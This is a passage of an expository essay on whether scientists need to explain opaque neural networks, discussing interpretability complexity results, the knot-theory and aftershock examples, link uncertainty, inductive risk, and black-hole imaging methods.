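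The proofs concern the worst case, which includes networks that someone could design to encode difficult puzzles. Circuits may be easier to find in trained networks. Engineers checking chip designs routinely solve logic problems with huge numbers of variables, although the general problem is NP-hard, because real chips are not the worst case. This offers only hope, because training rewards accurate predictions, and it isn't known whether it also tends to produce networks whose circuits are easy to find.

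Less ambitious searches can be fast. Suppose we want a circuit that works on a given input and contains at least one unit that it can't do without. We can put the network's 1,000 units in any order and delete them from the front. The network works with none deleted and fails with all deleted, so at some point deleting one more unit makes a working circuit fail. We can find such a point in about ten tests by checking the halfway mark, then the middle of the half in which the circuit goes from working to failing, and so on. The resulting circuit may contain many units it doesn't need, but the search identifies one that it does.

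The proofs also concern searches for circuits, and researchers don't always find explanations by searching. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that no general algorithm could find the best explanation of every network for every purpose, and say that researchers need some prior theory of the network or its data. Once Nanda and colleagues recognised waves in the weights of the adding network, they had such a theory and didn't have to test every possible circuit. In a network trained on unfamiliar scientific data, the hard part may be having the right idea, and we can't work out from the complexity results how long that will take.

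## Does science need the opacity removed?

Scientists use networks that nobody can explain, often with excellent results. Several philosophers argue that the opacity does no harm in many of these cases. They are right about more cases than one might expect, but some of their best examples involve a partial explanation of the network.

### Where a hypothesis comes from

The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because of experiments, so it doesn't matter that nobody can examine the daydream. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with a claim, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is true.

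Duede applies this distinction to networks. Scientists who offer an output as a finding have to justify it, and he thinks they usually can't without knowing how the network arrived at it. He counts predicted protein structures among such outputs. If an output only suggests a hypothesis that scientists then justify by other means, they don't need to explain the network.

His best example comes from knot theory. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, and mathematicians tell knots apart by their invariants, quantities that stay the same no matter how you bend or stretch the loop. Some invariants come from geometry and others from algebra. In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues looked for a connection between the two kinds by training a network to predict a knot's signature, an algebraic invariant, from its geometric invariants. The network's predictions were correct about 78% of the time,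 compared with 25% for guessing.

So there was probably a connection, but the score gave no indication of what it was. The team then calculated how strongly each input affected the loss:

r = average of |∂L/∂x|

Here L is the loss, x is one of the geometric invariants, and the average runs over the training examples. The three inputs that stood out were the longitudinal translation λ and the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation μ, which describe the shape of the space close to the knot. The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope, which is the real part of λ/μ. For example, if λ = 10 and μ = 2 + i, then λ/μ = 4 − 2i, and the slope is 4.

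They conjectured a relation between slope and signature, constructed knots that violated it, and revised it. They then proved that there is a constant c such that every hyperbolic knot (the type to which these geometric invariants apply) satisfies

|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × vol / inj³

Here vol is the volume of the space around the knot, and inj measures, roughly, how narrow that space gets. So if the right-hand side is small, a knot with a slope of 4 has a signature close to 2. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so the theorem would still be true even if the 78% turned out to be due to a programming error.

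Duede considers the objection that calculating each input's influence was already a way of interpreting the network. He replies that the inputs were never opaque, that the team could have found the same three by trying different combinations, and that the proof doesn't depend on the calculation. He is right about the proof. But trying different combinations would also show what information the prediction depends on, much like data planing. With a dozen inputs, for example, someone could train a network on each of the 220 possible sets of three and compare the scores. The mathematicians didn't need to know the network's steps to arrive at their conjecture, but they did need to reduce its what-opacity a little.

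The same is true of Duede's second case, in which a network predicted the locations of earthquake aftershocks with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. The researchers compared its predictions with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all the variation. They never looked inside the network, but they did partly explain what it does. (Later work found that a model with only two adjustable numbers predicts aftershocks about as well.)

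In mathematics, an opaque network can even supply the justification. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) discusses the theorem that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1977 with a program that checked 1,834 cases. Duede and Davey accept this as mathematical knowledge because the program carried out reasoning that its authors understood. If a network that had never made a mistake approved the same cases, they would count this only as inductive evidence. But if the network wrote out a proof and a transparent program checked it, we would know the theorem, even if the proof were too long for anyone to read.

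If a network outputs a colouring of a particular map, for example, anyone can confirm that the colours on either side of each border differ. That check is enough, however the network found the colouring. No program can check a diagnosis or a predicted protein structure as conclusively, so scientists have to rely on further observations.

### Is the missing evidence a bigger problem than the opacity?

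Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that link uncertainty, the lack of evidence connecting a model to its target system, is mainly what limits our understanding of the world. Users often don't know in detail how parts of a model work. For example, a climate model may need to compute factorials, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. One program multiplies as it goes along, and another sets up all the multiplications first, but a climate scientist doesn't need to know which one the model uses.

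Sullivan accepts that we could understand very little from a model if we knew only its inputs and outputs. She thinks we know more than this about networks, because modellers know how they trained and tested them and have tools that show roughly which parts of an input matter. To show that opacity isn't the obstacle to understanding, she compares three networks that she considers equally opaque.

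| Network | Evidence for the link | What people can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| recognises skin cancer in photographs | extensive, since doctors already judge moles by their appearance | why a particular mole may need a biopsy |
| predicts diseases from medical records | partial | that such predictions are possible, and which correlations deserve study |
| predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites | very weak | almost nothing about the causes of sexual orientation |

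Researchers wanted to use the third network to support a theory about hormones before birth. Given five photographs of each person, the network achieved an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. But it relied partly on grooming and on how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones.

The comparison shows that link uncertainty matters, because the networks differ in how uncertain their links are and people can learn more from some than from others. It can't show that opacity doesn't matter, since all three networks are equally opaque. For that, Sullivan would need networks with equally good evidence for the link but different degrees of opacity. Her third case even suggests that opacity does matter. We know that the network's link to hormones is so weak because someone found out what it uses, which is grooming.

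Critics reply that her conclusion depends on what we mean by understanding. In a weak sense, scientists understand more as soon as a network shows that something is predictable, suggests a possible cause or points to a promising experiment, and an opaque network can do all of this. In a stronger, explanatory sense, they have to know why something happens. Correct predictions aren't enough for this, because the network may make them for the wrong reasons.

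The critics also reject the comparison with factorials. A climate scientist may not know the program, but knows the rule for calculating the factorial of any number. Nobody can state such a rule for recognising handwritten digits. Even if every pixel is black or white, there are 2^784, or about 10^236, possible images of 28 by 28 pixels, and people have labelled only a tiny fraction of them.

Their best point is that we can't neatly separate link uncertainty from opacity. In a well-known case, a model learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. The records were correct, but these patients died less often because hospitals had given them intensive care. A doctor who used the model to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. Finding out that the model uses asthma this way makes it less opaque and also tells doctors something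 about how it is linked to the disease.

The critics hope that theorems about accuracy on new cases will help, because a network with a guaranteed low error rate would probably not rely on misleading correlations. This seems too optimistic, because guarantees like the earlier one for short descriptions assume that new cases come from the same source as the training examples. As long as the hospitals keep giving patients with asthma intensive care, the misleading rule will stay accurate.

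### When mistakes are costly

Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, gives opacity more weight than she did before. Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a claim that turns out to be false, and it is more serious when mistakes do more harm. Sullivan argues that higher risk calls for stricter checks of a model against the world and more transparency about its inferences, even if scientists are asking the same question.

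Suppose two classifiers each misclassify 100 out of 10,000 images. Mistakes about possible asteroids cost astronomers some time, while mistakes about moles may leave some patients untreated. More testing may not be enough to meet these higher stakes, because an overall error rate of 1% can conceal a much higher rate in a small group. If 300 of the mole images show dark skin, and 70 of the mistakes are in that group, the classifier gets 23% of those images wrong and only 0.3% of the rest. The network in Sullivan's example did learn mainly from images of white skin, and it was unreliable on other skin. Testing each group separately reveals such a problem only if someone has thought of the right groups. Knowing what the network uses can suggest which groups to test.

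### Could a prediction be an explanation?

Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, examines what explanatory understanding would require. One of his examples is a set of 32 networks that predict the weather worldwide from a few measurements, almost as well as a leading conventional model. He writes out a network's prediction as an argument:

1. The measurements that the network receives are correct.
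2. The later weather depends on these measurements as the network's function specifies.
3. Therefore, the weather will be as the network predicts.

An explanation can also take the form of an argument, but it must meet some further condition, and philosophers disagree about which one. Beisbart examines whether a network could meet the condition set by any of the main accounts.

| An explanation must contain or provide | Does the weather network do this? |
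|---|---|
| a law of nature | its function isn't a known law, but it might contain one |
| the causes of the event | earlier temperatures are among its inputs, but nobody knows whether it uses them as causes or only as signs of something else |
| a mechanism | perhaps, if its internal steps correspond to processes in the atmosphere |
| unification, a pattern of argument that explains many different things | probably not, since it predicts only the weather |

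A conventional weather simulation does better, even though no human could follow all its calculations. Its programmers built in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow in general, so they know that it contains laws. Beisbart concludes that the main problem is the lack of a higher-level description of what the network does with information about the weather, rather than the number of steps. In the few cases where scientists have such a description, they have often supplied much of the explanation themselves. He calls Lemos and colleagues' rediscovery of Newton's law "explanation in, explanation out".

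Even if a network contains an explanation, scientists must know what it is, have reason to accept it and be able to reason with it. Beisbart points out that reducing link uncertainty doesn't achieve this. For example, suppose a network has correctly predicted storms from barometer readings for a hundred years. We would have overwhelming evidence that its predictions track the weather, but that evidence wouldn't explain why storms occur.

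Scientists can sometimes learn about causes from a model without examining its inner workings, by running it several times. In one study that Beisbart discusses, Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger used a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, to model the earth's temperature. The model reproduced the observed warming only when they included human influences on the earth's energy balance, so they could infer that people had caused at least some of the warming.

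This inference is risky for unfamiliar systems. The storm network predicts a storm if someone lowers the barometer reading in its input, but moving a barometer's needle doesn't cause a storm. The reading is a proxy for the air pressure, which moving the needle doesn't change. Climate scientists can rely on the inference about warming because they already know how greenhouse gases affect the temperature.

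### Checking images of black holes

Opaque methods can still be reliable, and astronomers have developed good ways to check whether they are. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to make images of black holes. Its team published the first image, which shows the black hole in the galaxy M87, in 2019 from observations made in 2017. An image from 2021 observations took until 2025. Planned extensions to the telescope would produce far more data, so researchers are developing faster methods that use machine learning.

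With so few telescopes, many different images fit the same data, and an algorithm has to choose among them using assumptions, such as that the image is smooth. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) describe how the team uses several algorithms and compares the results. A ring appears whichever algorithm the team uses. The positions of the bright spots on the ring differ from one algorithm to another, so the team treats them as products of the method.

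Doboszewski and Elder would trust an opaque network under similar conditions. Its training data should cover a wide range of physical possibilities, and its users should keep track of possible biases. They should first test it on objects that astronomers have already studied by other means, and trust it on other objects only where it agrees with independent methods. Under these conditions, Doboszewski and Elder see little need for an explanation of the network. This contradicts Duede's view that scientists generally need one when they offer an output as a finding.

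A search for asteroids in images from the Hubble Space Telescope supports them. Volunteers marked 1,488 trails that asteroids had left in the images, and a network trained on these found 2,487 more candidates. Astronomers examined the candidates and confirmed 1,701, or 68%. They didn't need to know why the network had picked out the other 32%, because they could reject them. But this check reveals only false alarms, not trails the network missed. Misses would matter more at the Large Hadron Collider, where the automatic procedures discard most collisions for good, so nobody could go back later to look for a kind of event that the tests hadn't included.

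The most worrying opacity that Doboszewski and Elder find is in astronomers' simulations, not in machine learning. Astronomers compared simulations of the hot gas around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy with eleven properties inferred from observations. No simulation matched all eleven. The physics may be incomplete, one of the measurements may be wrong, or the calculations may not be precise enough. The simulations are so complex that astronomers can't tell which, so they don't know what to change.

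A transparent method isn't always enough either. PRIMO, a machine-learning method that isn't a deep network, learned from 30,720 simulated images how fine details tend to accompany coarser ones. Its image of the black hole in M87 is about twice as sharp as the original. Doboszewski and Elder advise against relying on details finer than the telescopes can resolve, because astronomers have no independent way to check them. Checking them would take better observations, even with a full explanation of how PRIMO works.

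### What an internal explanation can add

Checking a method against independent evidence can be enough when someone only needs to know that it works under familiar conditions. This is less helpful if the evidence reflects the same mistake as the method. Records from the same hospitals would confirm the misleading rule about asthma, and records from a hospital with a different policy might reveal the problem only after patients had died. Doctors who know that a model treats asthma as a good sign can object before anyone uses it, though they still need their medical knowledge to recognise that the rule is misleading.

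An explanation can also help predict where a network will fail. In a study that Doboszewski and Elder discuss, researchers trained networks on about a million galaxies from 2,000 simulated universes. A network could use the properties of a single galaxy to infer how much matter its universe contained, to within about 10%. But a network trained on one family of simulations failed on another, and nobody knows exactly why. The researchers discovered the failure because they had two families to compare. They don't have the correct answers for real galaxies in advance, but if they knew which properties the network used, they could check whether real galaxies resemble the simulated ones in those respects.

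Scientists may also want an idea they don't yet have, and checking a network won't give them one. Further tests of the knot network would have made its accuracy more certain without leading anyone to the natural slope. Davies and colleagues could construct the slope from three of the network's inputs, which already had names. Researchers looking for unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero had to search its activations, because the squares and pieces in its input were not enough. If a network combines thousands of measurements into a useful quantity in its hidden layers, a list of the measurements that matter may be too long to suggest what that quantity is, in which case someone has to examine those layers.
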